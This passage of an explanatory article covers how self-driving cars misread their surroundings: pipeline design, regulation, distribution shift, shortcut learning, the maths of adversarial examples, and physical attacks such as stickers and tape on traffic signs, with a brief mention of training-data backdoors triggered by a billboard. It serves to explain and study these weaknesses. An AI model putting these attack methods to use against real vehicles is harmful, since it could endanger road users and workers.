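# How self-driving cars misread their surroundings, and how they can be fooled without being hacked

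## How a self-driving car turns a street into a decision, and what counts as intrusion

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes by software, using sensor readings, a map and rules about what the car may do. Companies in the United States and China run such cars as taxis with nobody at the wheel. Many more cars on sale have a weaker form of the technology that needs an attentive driver.

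The software can misread a street even when every component works. Rain, worn paint, oddly arranged cones or a sign that someone has altered can cause this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, covers such cases under "operational safety", which concerns hazards that arise without a system fault. It treats hazards from malfunctions separately, as "functional safety". In its original wording, since amended, the examples of operational hazards include false and missed detections, fog, shadows and sunlight. A car that brakes for a shadow has an operational safety problem.

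### From the sensors to the wheels

*Navigating through a construction zone*, a video page from the self-driving truck developer Aurora, shows one of its trucks passing roadworks. The truck's system detects the work zone from more than 400 metres away, identifies cones that stick into its lane, slows, steers round them and returns to the right-hand lane once it has passed the workers. This is the company's own account of one successful run, so it illustrates the task but does not measure reliability.

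*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveys 53 papers on attacks against driving software and defences for it. It divides that software into perception, localisation, prediction and planning. Sensors come before these four parts, and vehicle control comes after them.

**Sensors.** Cameras record colour and shape. LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and produces a cloud of points, a few of which lie on each cone. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. Waymo (2021), the largest American robotaxi company, stresses that its radar works in snow, fog and rain. The sensors pass on images, points and echoes, none of which are labelled "cone" yet.

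**Perception** turns those readings into a list of objects, signs, lanes and free space. An entry might be "traffic cone, 60 metres ahead, half a metre inside the lane". Most systems combine data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene, a step called sensor fusion, and track each object over time.

**Localisation and map.** Localisation works out the car's position, usually on a stored map. Waymo (2020) describes its map as a record of the road's permanent features, so live perception has to handle any closure missing from the map. *Navigating Construction*, by the trucking company Kodiak, describes a work zone with a closed left lane that Kodiak's trucks had already encountered. A later truck therefore had the zone on its map and could treat it much like ordinary road. The same stretch had dots of paint down the middle of the lane, perhaps left over from old lane lines, which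 Kodiak calls confusing for people and trucks alike. If the map were out of date, the planner would receive two open lanes from the map and one from perception, and the system would have to resolve the conflict.

**Prediction** receives the tracked objects and estimates where each will be in the next few seconds. The cones will stay put. The van in the next lane will probably keep its speed, and the worker beside the barrier might step out.

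**The planner** receives all of this and chooses what to do. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes three layers that industrial systems typically use. Route planning selects the roads. Behavioural planning makes choices such as whether to keep going, stop or change lane. Local planning then turns the choice into an exact path. At the cones, the behavioural layer checks whether the remaining width fits the car plus a safety buffer (the clearance the planner adds around obstacles). If it doesn't, the layer checks whether the next lane is free.

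**Control** receives the path and issues steering, throttle and brake commands.

An error at one stage can cause errors in the stages that follow. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines that act physically, warns that perception errors may lead directly to unsafe movement, because planning and control rely on what perception reports. But Shen and colleagues note that a missed object may do no harm if it is still far away, or if object tracking keeps estimating its position until the detector finds it again. An experiment that fools a detector therefore doesn't show that a car would drive wrongly, and only about a quarter of the evaluations in their survey measured driving behaviour.

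### Which parts learn and which follow written rules

Engineers train some of these parts by feeding a neural network many examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs are right. They write other parts as ordinary code, such as a rule that treats the lane as blocked if the gap is narrower than the car. Almost all companies train the perception part, but they differ in whether they train the later parts or write them as code.

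Some companies have adopted end-to-end driving models, in which one trained network turns sensor input into a path or controls. Shen and colleagues' 2022 account, that industry overwhelmingly used separate modules and used end-to-end models only for demonstrations, is therefore out of date. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the British company Wayve trains a single model for the whole driving task and that Tesla scrapped its older code for an end-to-end design. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded in the article that modules were much easier to debug, but said his team had found it very hard to write human values down as code.

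Waymo's design lies somewhere in between. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes one large model whose components exchange both learned embeddings (strings of numbers that no person can read directly) and explicit lists of objects, their attributes and the layout of the lanes. According to the newsletter ByteByteGo, the model also forecasts other road users' movements, generates candidate paths and produces signals for checking them. Waymo (2026) also describes a division by speed, with fast sensor fusion for moment-to-moment control and a slower model that handles both images and language for rare, complicated scenes.

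Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, since even the best models hallucinate and a moving car has no refresh button. His claim deserves some discount because he is talking about rivals. Still, the design affects how engineers investigate a failure. They can find the line of code if a written rule stopped the car at the cones, but if a trained network stopped it, they have to vary the scene and infer the reason from what changes.

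### Assistance, driverless operation and the limits of approval

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, but at both levels the driver watches the road throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions but may require the driver to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver within limited conditions, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere. The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3, because systems from Level 3 upwards perform the complete driving task, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

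Below that line, the human remains responsible. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for driver assistance, requires the car to monitor the driver's hands or eyes, warn a driver who stops paying attention, and stop if the warnings fail. It also acknowledges that as the system performs better, the driver trusts it more and supervises it less closely. Monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

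If the software in a Level 2 car overlooks the cones, the driver can still brake, so a crash happens only if the driver also fails. A driverless car acts on the mistake unless another part of the system catches it. If the software stops the car needlessly, an attentive driver can press the accelerator and lose only a second, while an empty robotaxi stays stopped in the lane.

When a driverless car cannot continue, it falls back to a minimal risk condition, which the European Commission defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Remote assistance staff may then help. Under the same European rules, they may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes, but they may not drive the car. Stopping can still be dangerous, depending on where the car stops. Wan and colleagues give the examples of emergency braking on a motorway exit ramp and a blocked street where other drivers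 have to pull out into oncoming traffic.

Regulators also limit where self-driving cars may operate. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it for. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft of the new UN rules requires manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types, road conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic. California already approves these domains one company at a time. Its motor vehicle department approved Waymo's on 21 November 2025, and Waymo then filed a statement and map of the domain with the state's utilities commission.

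A UN forum adopted the rules on automated driving in June 2026. They require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They do not cover assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One of the legal texts, the draft regulation that the United Nations (2026) circulated on 30 July, is still in a six-month objection period and not yet in force.

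An operational design domain leaves out most small changes to a scene, though. A dry city street in daylight stays inside the domain even if somebody has moved the cones. The scene can meet every condition on the approval certificate and still differ from anything in the training data, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift.

### Where the change enters

In everyday speech, "hacking" a car can mean breaking into its computer or fooling its cameras, and lawyers have not settled how broadly the word applies. For engineering purposes, it is useful to distinguish the two by where the change is made. Intrusion means gaining access to a system's software, data or network in order to read or change them, while environmental manipulation means changing what the sensors detect in the world without that access.

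| Where the change enters | Examples | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The street | Moved cones, a sticker on a sign, lane lines from a projector | Environmental manipulation |
| The sensor's input | Laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR, false satellite signals | Environmental manipulation |
| The data stream | Replaced camera frames, altered steering commands | Intrusion |
| The code or the training data | Malware, a hidden trigger planted during training | Intrusion |

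Some attacks combine intrusion with changes to the car's surroundings. Shen and colleagues cite one in which the attacker tampers with a driving model's training so that a certain pattern on a roadside billboard later triggers the wrong behaviour. Without that tampering, the billboard has no effect.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tried several of these entry points on small research vehicles that follow a track at walking pace with a single camera. Most of their attacks require an attacker who is already inside the system and can alter images before they reach the model, change steering commands after they leave it, or delay the data. The exception uses a projector to throw false lane lines onto the floor. These lines pulled the steering well off course while processing time and frame rate stayed close to normal,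 so a monitor that checks for an overloaded computer would not have detected the attack. The research vehicles are much simpler than a robotaxi with several kinds of sensor, but this limitation of the monitor doesn't depend on the vehicle's size.

The standard protections against intrusion have a similar blind spot. Suppose someone drags a row of cones across an open lane at night, and the car's camera records them accurately. Authentication confirms that the image came from that camera. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading it in transit, and the integrity check that normally goes with encryption would detect any alteration. Code signing confirms that the software is the version the manufacturer released. All the checks correctly pass because the image and the code are genuine, but none of them tests whether the street is still as the road authority left it.

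A receiver could in principle verify the sender of a satellite signal, but a traffic cone has no sender to verify. A second sensor would not necessarily help either, because LiDAR would correctly detect the same cones. The cones falsely imply that someone with authority has closed the lane, and only outside evidence, such as a current list of roadworks, could contradict that. Cars still need cryptographic protection against everything in the lower half of the table.

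### Three causes and two errors

The same wrong act at the same cones can have quite different causes.

The most common cause of misreading is presumably natural variation. Waymo (2023) mentions cones "in all colors and sizes" and lanes that close without the proper signs. Kodiak's leftover paint is another example. Nobody intends these scenes to mislead a car, and a company that drives enough miles can estimate how often they occur.

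Anyone can make mischief for a self-driving car without technical knowledge, for example by moving a cone or leaving a cardboard box by the kerb. Wan and colleagues report that human drivers took advantage of Waymo's overcautious cars at stop signs, so the cars had trouble pulling away.

In an optimised attack, the attacker starts from the model and computes a pattern or position that will cause a particular mistake. The result is often an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a trained model produces the wrong output. Two-thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed assume complete knowledge of the target system, and fewer than a tenth assume none, so these attacks may not carry over easily to a commercial car whose internals are secret.

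The boundaries are not always clear in practice. Wan and colleagues used full access to planning code to find where an innocent-looking box would stop a car, but placing the box takes no skill once someone knows the spot. They acknowledge that such stops can also happen without an attacker. They argue that an attacker adds control over time and place, and could make the car stop outside a fire station, for example, and do it again the next day.

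Whatever the cause, the car can make one of two errors at the cones. It can take blocked space for open and drive in among the workers. TechSpot's *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* describes a recall over this error. Or it can take open space for blocked, and stop or give up its route. In the research literature, a hidden vehicle ahead can lead to the first error and a false obstacle to the second. With the same sensors and software, a planner that requires more certainty before it proceeds will hit fewer things but stall more often, so designers cannot simply eliminate both errors. Wan and colleagues suspect that companies tend to favour stalling because of the damage a single fatal crash can do to a business.

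Perception need not be at fault in either case. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo car that stood for more than ten minutes near cones that did not block its way. They suspected the planner because the display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, though Waymo published no official cause. The car called for remote help twice, and the help made matters worse. A June 2021 reply in the comments under Brad Ideas' *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation*, apparently about the same incident, attributes a somewhat different account to Waymo, in which the map was correct and the software placed every cone correctly but asked for advice because it could not interpret them, and the remote staff gave the wrong advice.

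## Why a trained recogniser changes its answer when the scene changes a little

Waymo's car apparently placed every cone correctly and still got stuck. In other cases the car's perception goes wrong, sometimes on a scene that differs only slightly from one it handles well. A classifier is the simplest model that shows why. It takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "school bus". Cars use detectors, which also locate each object but rely on the same kind of trained network and have many of the same weaknesses.

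### A label for every possible image

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, three per pixel, so one can treat the picture as a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Training divides this space into regions, each with a label. The training pictures determine where the borders between regions run near them. Elsewhere, the borders fall wherever the network's arithmetic happens to put them, and the classifier still returns a label because it has no other output.

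Most points in that space look like static. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network they had trained on handwritten digits. The network gave some digit a probability above one half for 98% of the images, and its average confidence in those mistakes was 93%. They concluded that such models behave reasonably only on a "very thin manifold" around the training data, which is something like a thin sheet running through the space.

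Engineers usually test a recogniser's accuracy by shuffling their pictures, training the model on most of them and testing it on the rest. The test pictures are new to the model, but they come from the same cameras, streets and seasons as the training pictures. A score of 99% is therefore good evidence about more pictures of the same kind, but very weak evidence about a season or street layout that the collection left out. Such a difference between the training pictures and what the car later meets is called distribution shift, and this test cannot measure its effect.

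### Shortcuts that pass the test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the star is at the top right or bottom left, and the moon is at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when position no longer matches shape, its accuracy drops to the level of guessing. It had learned to use position instead of shape, and training did not correct this because position predicted the label just as well.

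Some researchers define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails on systematically different data. If several rules work equally well, a network cannot determine from the pictures alone which one its designers intended.

Driving data probably contain many shortcuts like this. Suppose almost every stop sign in a collection stands on a post to the right of a junction. A network could then rely partly on the post and the junction, pass every test on pictures held back from the collection, and miss a stop sign that a road worker holds up in the middle of a block. Engineers can collect pictures of that case, but they have to think of it first, because, as Geirhos and colleagues argue, making a data set orders of magnitude larger does not remove its systematic biases.

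### How tiny changes add up

Networks also give wrong answers after changes that people can't see, unlike moving a star to another corner. Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation for these errors.

Take a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. An attacker may change every input, but each by no more than a small amount e. To push the total up as far as possible, the attacker adds e to every input with a positive weight and subtracts e from every input with a negative one. Each input then raises the total by e times the size of its weight, so altogether:

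shift = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e × n × m

Here n is the number of inputs and m is the mean absolute weight. With 1,000 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.5 and e = 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 5.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, which a person would be very unlikely to notice. But the effect on the answer is large. A classifier that uses the standard logistic function to turn its total into a probability would go from 12% "stop sign" at a total of −2 to 95% at +3.

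Random noise of the same size has much less effect because most of the small pushes cancel. If all thousand weights have size 0.5 and each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical shift is about 0.16, roughly thirty times smaller than the worst-case shift. A recogniser can thus be quite stable under a camera's ordinary noise but extremely sensitive to changes in one particular direction. The worst-case shift also grows with the number of inputs, provided the average weight does not shrink proportionally, and a camera image has far more than a thousand inputs.

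Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with e = 0.25, a change that is visible but leaves the digits readable. Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them largely from pieces that behave almost linearly, since those are easier to train. So Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether raising or lowering each input would increase the network's error, then moved every input by e in that direction. This one step, the fast gradient sign method, made a deep network misread 89% of the digits, with an average confidence of 98%. On a photograph, an e of 0.007, about the smallest brightness step that the image file can store, changed a large network's label.

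The linear argument doesn't hold exactly for deep networks. It assumes that a photograph and its altered copy lie within the same linear piece of the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that the two images lie on different pieces, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The recipe still works, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a step of this kind succeeds on certain networks with random weights, so the weakness can exist before any training. The linear argument still seems fair as an approximation that explains why harmful changes are so easy to find.

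### Features that predict well and break easily

The linear argument leaves open how these changes relate to the objects in the picture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that the changes alter real information that people happen not to use.

A feature here is any number that can be computed from an image, such as how furry it is. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the correct label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) across the data is clearly positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker replaces each image x with the worst permitted nearby image. A dog's ears would be robust, while some faint regularity in the texture might be useful but fragile. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for how well it predicts the label, so the network ends up using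 both kinds.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they chose a class at random, altered the image very slightly until an existing network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the new labels would look like nonsense. A photograph that plainly shows a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

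The visible content could hardly have helped the network, because it had almost no relation to the new labels. So the network must have learned mostly from the faint alterations, and what it learned also applied to real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge Gabriel Goh's finding that the visible features in the collection still provide a small amount of usable information. But in a stricter version of the experiment, they gave all photographs of one class the same wrong label, so that relying on visible content would consistently produce the wrong answer, and the new network still scored 43.7%.

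The two accounts explain different things and are compatible. The linear argument explains how thousands of invisible changes can produce a large effect, and why a single step that takes little computation finds them. The account of Ilyas and colleagues explains why training makes a network depend on such faint patterns. Both also explain why an altered image that fools one model often fools another, which matters for anyone who wants to attack a car without access to its software. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to models ending up with similar weights when they learn the same task. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to models picking up the same fragile features, and they found that transferred attacks most often fooled the network designs that learned best from the mislabelled collection.

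Researchers still disagree about how much of the problem fragile features explain. Ilyas and colleagues concede in a footnote that other causes may exist, and mention altered images by Preetum Nakkiran that do not exploit fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights. The result on random networks also suggests other causes, since an untrained network has not learned any features from data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are useful in the way natural features are, since if they were, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. This matters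 for cars because an attack on a shared feature may also work on a secret commercial model, whereas an attack on one model's blind spot probably won't.

### Rotated buses and snowy photographs

A recogniser can fail without any attacker, after changes that a person would see and disregard.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception-v3, a widely used classifier at the time, on images of 30 traffic-related objects, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. The images were rendered from detailed 3D models against a plain background. In ordinary views, the classifier labelled 83% correctly. When the objects were placed and rotated at random, it was right in only 3.09% of poses for the median object. It labelled a fire truck in one odd position "fireboat" with 98% confidence. In some cases, turning a correctly classified object by about 10 degrees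 was enough to cause an error, as was tilting it by about 8 degrees, roughly the 14% gradient found on some city streets.

The 3% figure needs some care because the random poses include buses that are very far away or upside down, and a car will rarely meet an upside-down bus. Overturned vehicles do turn up on roads, though, and a car that meets one needs at least to detect a large obstacle. The classifier also tended to be less confident when it was wrong, which a well-designed system could use. But other models shared the weakness. Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, 99.4% also fooled another classifier trained on the same photographs, and 75.5% fooled YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection.

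In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption, including snow, frost, fog, motion blur and sensor noise, to a standard set of test photographs, at five levels of severity each. They averaged a model's performance over these naturally occurring corruptions, whereas an attack searches for the single worst change, so a model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

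On clean photographs, ResNet-50, a network design from 2015, made 55% as many errors as AlexNet, from 2012. On corrupted photographs it made 77% as many. Corruption added about as many errors for the newer network as for the older one. Both networks are now old and neither drove a car, but the results show that accuracy on clean pictures can improve quickly while resistance to bad conditions lags behind.

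### Fog, glare and obstacles in recent driving systems

Weather affects each sensor differently. According to *ObsDriveBench* (2026), fog, rain and darkness reduce contrast and add noise in camera images. Fog and rain, but not darkness, also scatter LiDAR's laser pulses, so fewer usable points come back. Radar is less affected but gives only a coarse picture of shapes.

*Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment that added artificial fog to driving images from Waymo's public data. In the densest fog, the model's recall, the share of objects present that it finds, was 0.076, so it missed more than nine objects in ten. Training separately for that level of fog raised recall to 0.232. Distribution shift therefore explains part of the failure. The rest may be due to information that never reached the camera, which no training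 can recover. Because the fog was artificial, the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figures.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varied several weather conditions together. Fog density and the height of the sun had the largest effect on detection, and the combination of thick fog and low light was the worst. In one case with no fog, rain or cloud, something hid part of an object, and at 30 miles per hour the resulting delay in detection was long enough to be potentially unsafe.

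Evidence also comes from public roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, is investigating Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a camera-only system that requires an attentive driver. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* recounts that NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after a Model Y with the system engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the case now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The cars have software meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it gave no warning until immediately before impact. In those crashes, Full Self-Driving either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla later updated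 the warning software, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

A failure rate cannot be calculated from the nine incidents, because nobody has published how many miles these cars drove in fog or glare, and NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. The drivers also failed to prevent the crashes. In July 2026 the case was still open and NHTSA had sent Tesla 24 further requests for information, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report that relays a story from the news site Electrek.

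A shift can also be in the situation, even when every object is easy to see. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving recordings, placing it on the path the vehicle had driven, half a second to two seconds ahead. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any change in a model's planned path had to come from the object. An ordinary detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images. They then tested six recent driving models that plan a path from camera images.

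Four of the six models hardly reacted. When a pedestrian was inserted, their share of safe plans rose by at most about two percentage points over plans made without the pedestrian in view. Alpamayo 1.5 had the best result of any model, with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, but 62% of its plans in that test were still unsafe. Excluding cases where hard braking could not have prevented a collision barely changed how much the models improved.

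The two Alpamayo models also write out their reasoning, which often mentioned the pedestrian, but the paths they planned usually did not account for the pedestrian. When the inserted object was a stationary car, Alpamayo 1.5 described it as stationary in only a third of cases. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect a bias from training data in which the vehicle ahead is usually moving, which would make this a shortcut like the star-and-moon example. After a short round of extra training on edited scenes, one of the other models braked much better, including for objects that were not in that training. The benchmark scores a single four-second plan, so it cannot show whether a car would have corrected itself a moment later.

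Those pedestrians and cars were familiar things in unexpected places. Theodoridis and colleagues cite Fail2Drive for unfamiliar obstacles. It is a set of simulated routes that pairs familiar conditions with changed ones, including obstacles absent from the training data. Fail2Drive reports consistent drops in performance under the changed conditions.

### A pattern that works from many viewpoints

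In the digit experiments, the tiny changes went straight into the computer, where the attacker controls every pixel. Someone who prints a pattern and fixes it to an object controls much less. The printer will get some of the colours wrong, and sunlight or headlights will alter them further. As a car approaches, the pattern also grows from a few pixels to many and its angle changes. An attack that depends on thousands of small, precise pixel changes can easily fail under these conditions.

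In early tests for *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), researchers printed stop signs altered with patterns meant to fool a detector and photographed them from various distances. Most of the patterns stopped working, and more of them failed as the distance grew. A follow-up paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), argued that a successful pattern would have to keep working despite changes in scale, viewing angle and lighting, as well as shifts in the box that the detector draws around the object.

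Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made that family of changes part of the calculation. The attacker first specifies a range of viewing conditions. The computer draws a batch of conditions from this range at random, simulates how the pattern would look under each, and works out how to alter the pattern so that the average score for the wrong label rises. It makes a small adjustment, draws new conditions and repeats. A penalty keeps the object's appearance close to the original. The method, called Expectation Over Transformation, looks for the pattern x′ that maximises

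average over t of [log P(wrong label | t(x′)) − λ × distance(t(x′), t(x))]

where t is one viewing condition, x is the original surface and λ sets how much visible change counts against the pattern.

An invented example shows why averaging matters. Suppose pattern A raises the score for the wrong label by 9 from the front, but lowers it by 1 from the side and by 2 from further away. Pattern B raises it by 4, 3 and 3 from the same positions. An attacker who considers only the front view would choose A. But across the three views, A raises the score by an average of 2 and B by about 3.3, so the method selects B.

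Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern computed to fool an image classifier, then photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs and "turtle" in two. It labelled a similarly printed baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs. These results refuted the idea that physical conditions reliably stop such patterns from working.

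Athalye and colleagues left open whether such patterns would work on roads. The method is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range, and for the printed objects the camera distance in the calculation varied only between 2.5 and 3 units, whereas a sign looks six times larger at 10 metres than at 60. Widening the range generally requires a more conspicuous pattern. They also had full access to the classifier, which only had to label an object in front of a camera, not find it in a street. A car also takes many pictures as it approaches a sign. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that attacks with a success rate of about 45% on single detections caused no stop-sign violations at common speeds, because object tracking had already registered the sign.

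### People make mistakes too

Human drivers also misread scenes, and machines are not alone in relying on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze until experimenters discovered that the animals were smelling the paint. People also use context, and react faster to objects in their usual surroundings.

People's errors differ from a network's in size and kind, though. Geirhos and colleagues say that people's answers get much less worse than a network's when the usual context is missing. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite experiments by Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam in which people coped better with noise and blur than networks did, even after the networks had trained on those distortions. The altered images that Ilyas and colleagues used would not mislead a person, because the dog still looks like a dog.

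The objection is strongest for fog and glare, where the human eye loses information too. But a sensible driver who cannot see will slow down, and NHTSA is largely examining whether Tesla's system detects in time that its cameras can no longer see.

A self-driving car could recognise its surroundings less accurately than a person and still be safer overall, because it never gets drunk or tired, so these errors don't show whether self-driving cars or human drivers crash more often. But cars that run the same software will tend to misread the same scene in the same way, whereas human mistakes vary from driver to driver. An attacker who finds a pattern that fools one of these cars may therefore be able to use it on all of them.

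## Traffic signs altered by stickers and posters

Traffic signs are well suited to testing whether a pattern developed on one model works on cars in general, because they are flat and easy to reach, and a single sign can make a car stop. A hiding attack makes the car miss a sign that is there, an appearing attack makes it report a sign that isn't, and a misreading attack makes it take one sign for another. Most experiments use stickers or printed posters because they are cheap, but attackers can also project the image of a sign onto a wall, or use written commands to mislead driving models that read text.

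### Stickers on a stop sign

In an early experiment that drew wide attention, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed a set of black and white stickers that would make a classifier read a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Their method, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, averages over many views, much as Athalye and colleagues did for the printed turtle, but it uses photographs of real signs as well as simulated views. It also confines the changes to patches that look like graffiti, which people often see on signs and ignore.

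In the laboratory, researchers photographed an altered stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. A classifier trained on American signs took it for a speed limit sign every time, though sometimes narrowly. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, it gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%. For the drive-by test, the researchers filmed the sign with a smartphone fixed to a car approaching at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The attack worked in 84.8% of those frames. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, took a stop sign with stickers for a speed limit of 80 in 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

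These rates apply to two classifiers that the researchers had built and knew completely. They also cut the sign out of each picture by hand before classifying it. When they cropped less exactly, the stickers produced the intended label in only 70% of cases on the first classifier and 60% on the second, although the label was usually still wrong. Lu and colleagues ran two ordinary detectors, which have to locate signs without manual cropping, on the same photographs and videos. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as unaltered ones.

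Lu and colleagues suggest several reasons. The classifiers worked on crops of only 32 by 32 pixels, so the stickers needed to change relatively few pixels. A neat crop also removes most of the effect of distance and angle, and avoids the shifts in a real detector's bounding box. Their objection was fair for this experiment but did not hold for long as a general rule, since Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved version of their method also fooled a detector. Neither group tested a car's own software.

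### Tape on a speed limit sign

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how researchers at the computer security company tested the idea outside the laboratory, on a moving car. They first fooled a classifier connected to a webcam, then tried the stickers on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both cars read signs with a Mobileye camera and its EyeQ3 chip, part of what Tesla called hardware pack 1. The camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph almost immediately. The researchers then simplified the stickers step by step, and the camera still read 85 when only a strip of black tape about two inches long remained on the digit 3.

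The misreading could also change the car's speed. These Teslas had a feature that let the driver set the cruise control to the speed limit the camera had read. When the driver double-tapped the lever to switch it on, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. McAfee found the attack seemed to work only with the first version of the feature, and called the work "highly academic" for the time being.

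Mobileye replied that such a change could fool human drivers too, and that it had designed the system to assist a driver, according to Bloomberg's *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020). The first point is somewhat plausible, since a 3 with a longer middle bar does look a little more like an 8. But a driver would probably doubt an 85 mph limit on an ordinary 35 mph road, and the car's planning software could make the same check by comparing a new limit with the type of road.

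Much of this hardware is now old. Tesla stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera did not misread the sign, though McAfee calls its testing of that car very limited. Neither company told McAfee of any plan to fix the cars already on the road. McAfee also noted that the newest Teslas at the time did not appear to read signs at all, but a later survey of car makers' websites and manuals lists Tesla among the brands whose cameras recognise them.

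### Four cars on a parking roof

That survey is part of a much broader test. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say which result belongs to which car, so their published list includes a fifth model they did not test: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They call the tested cars C1 to C4.

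Wang and colleagues concentrated on hiding attacks and used transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds a pattern on a model whose workings are public and then tries it on one whose workings are secret. They chose the three earlier methods that had transferred between research models in physical tests. These were RP2, the improved sticker method from Eykholt's group, SIB, from 2019, and FTE, from 2022. None of the inventors had released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks. On research models, the rebuilt versions hid signs about as often as the originals, or more often.

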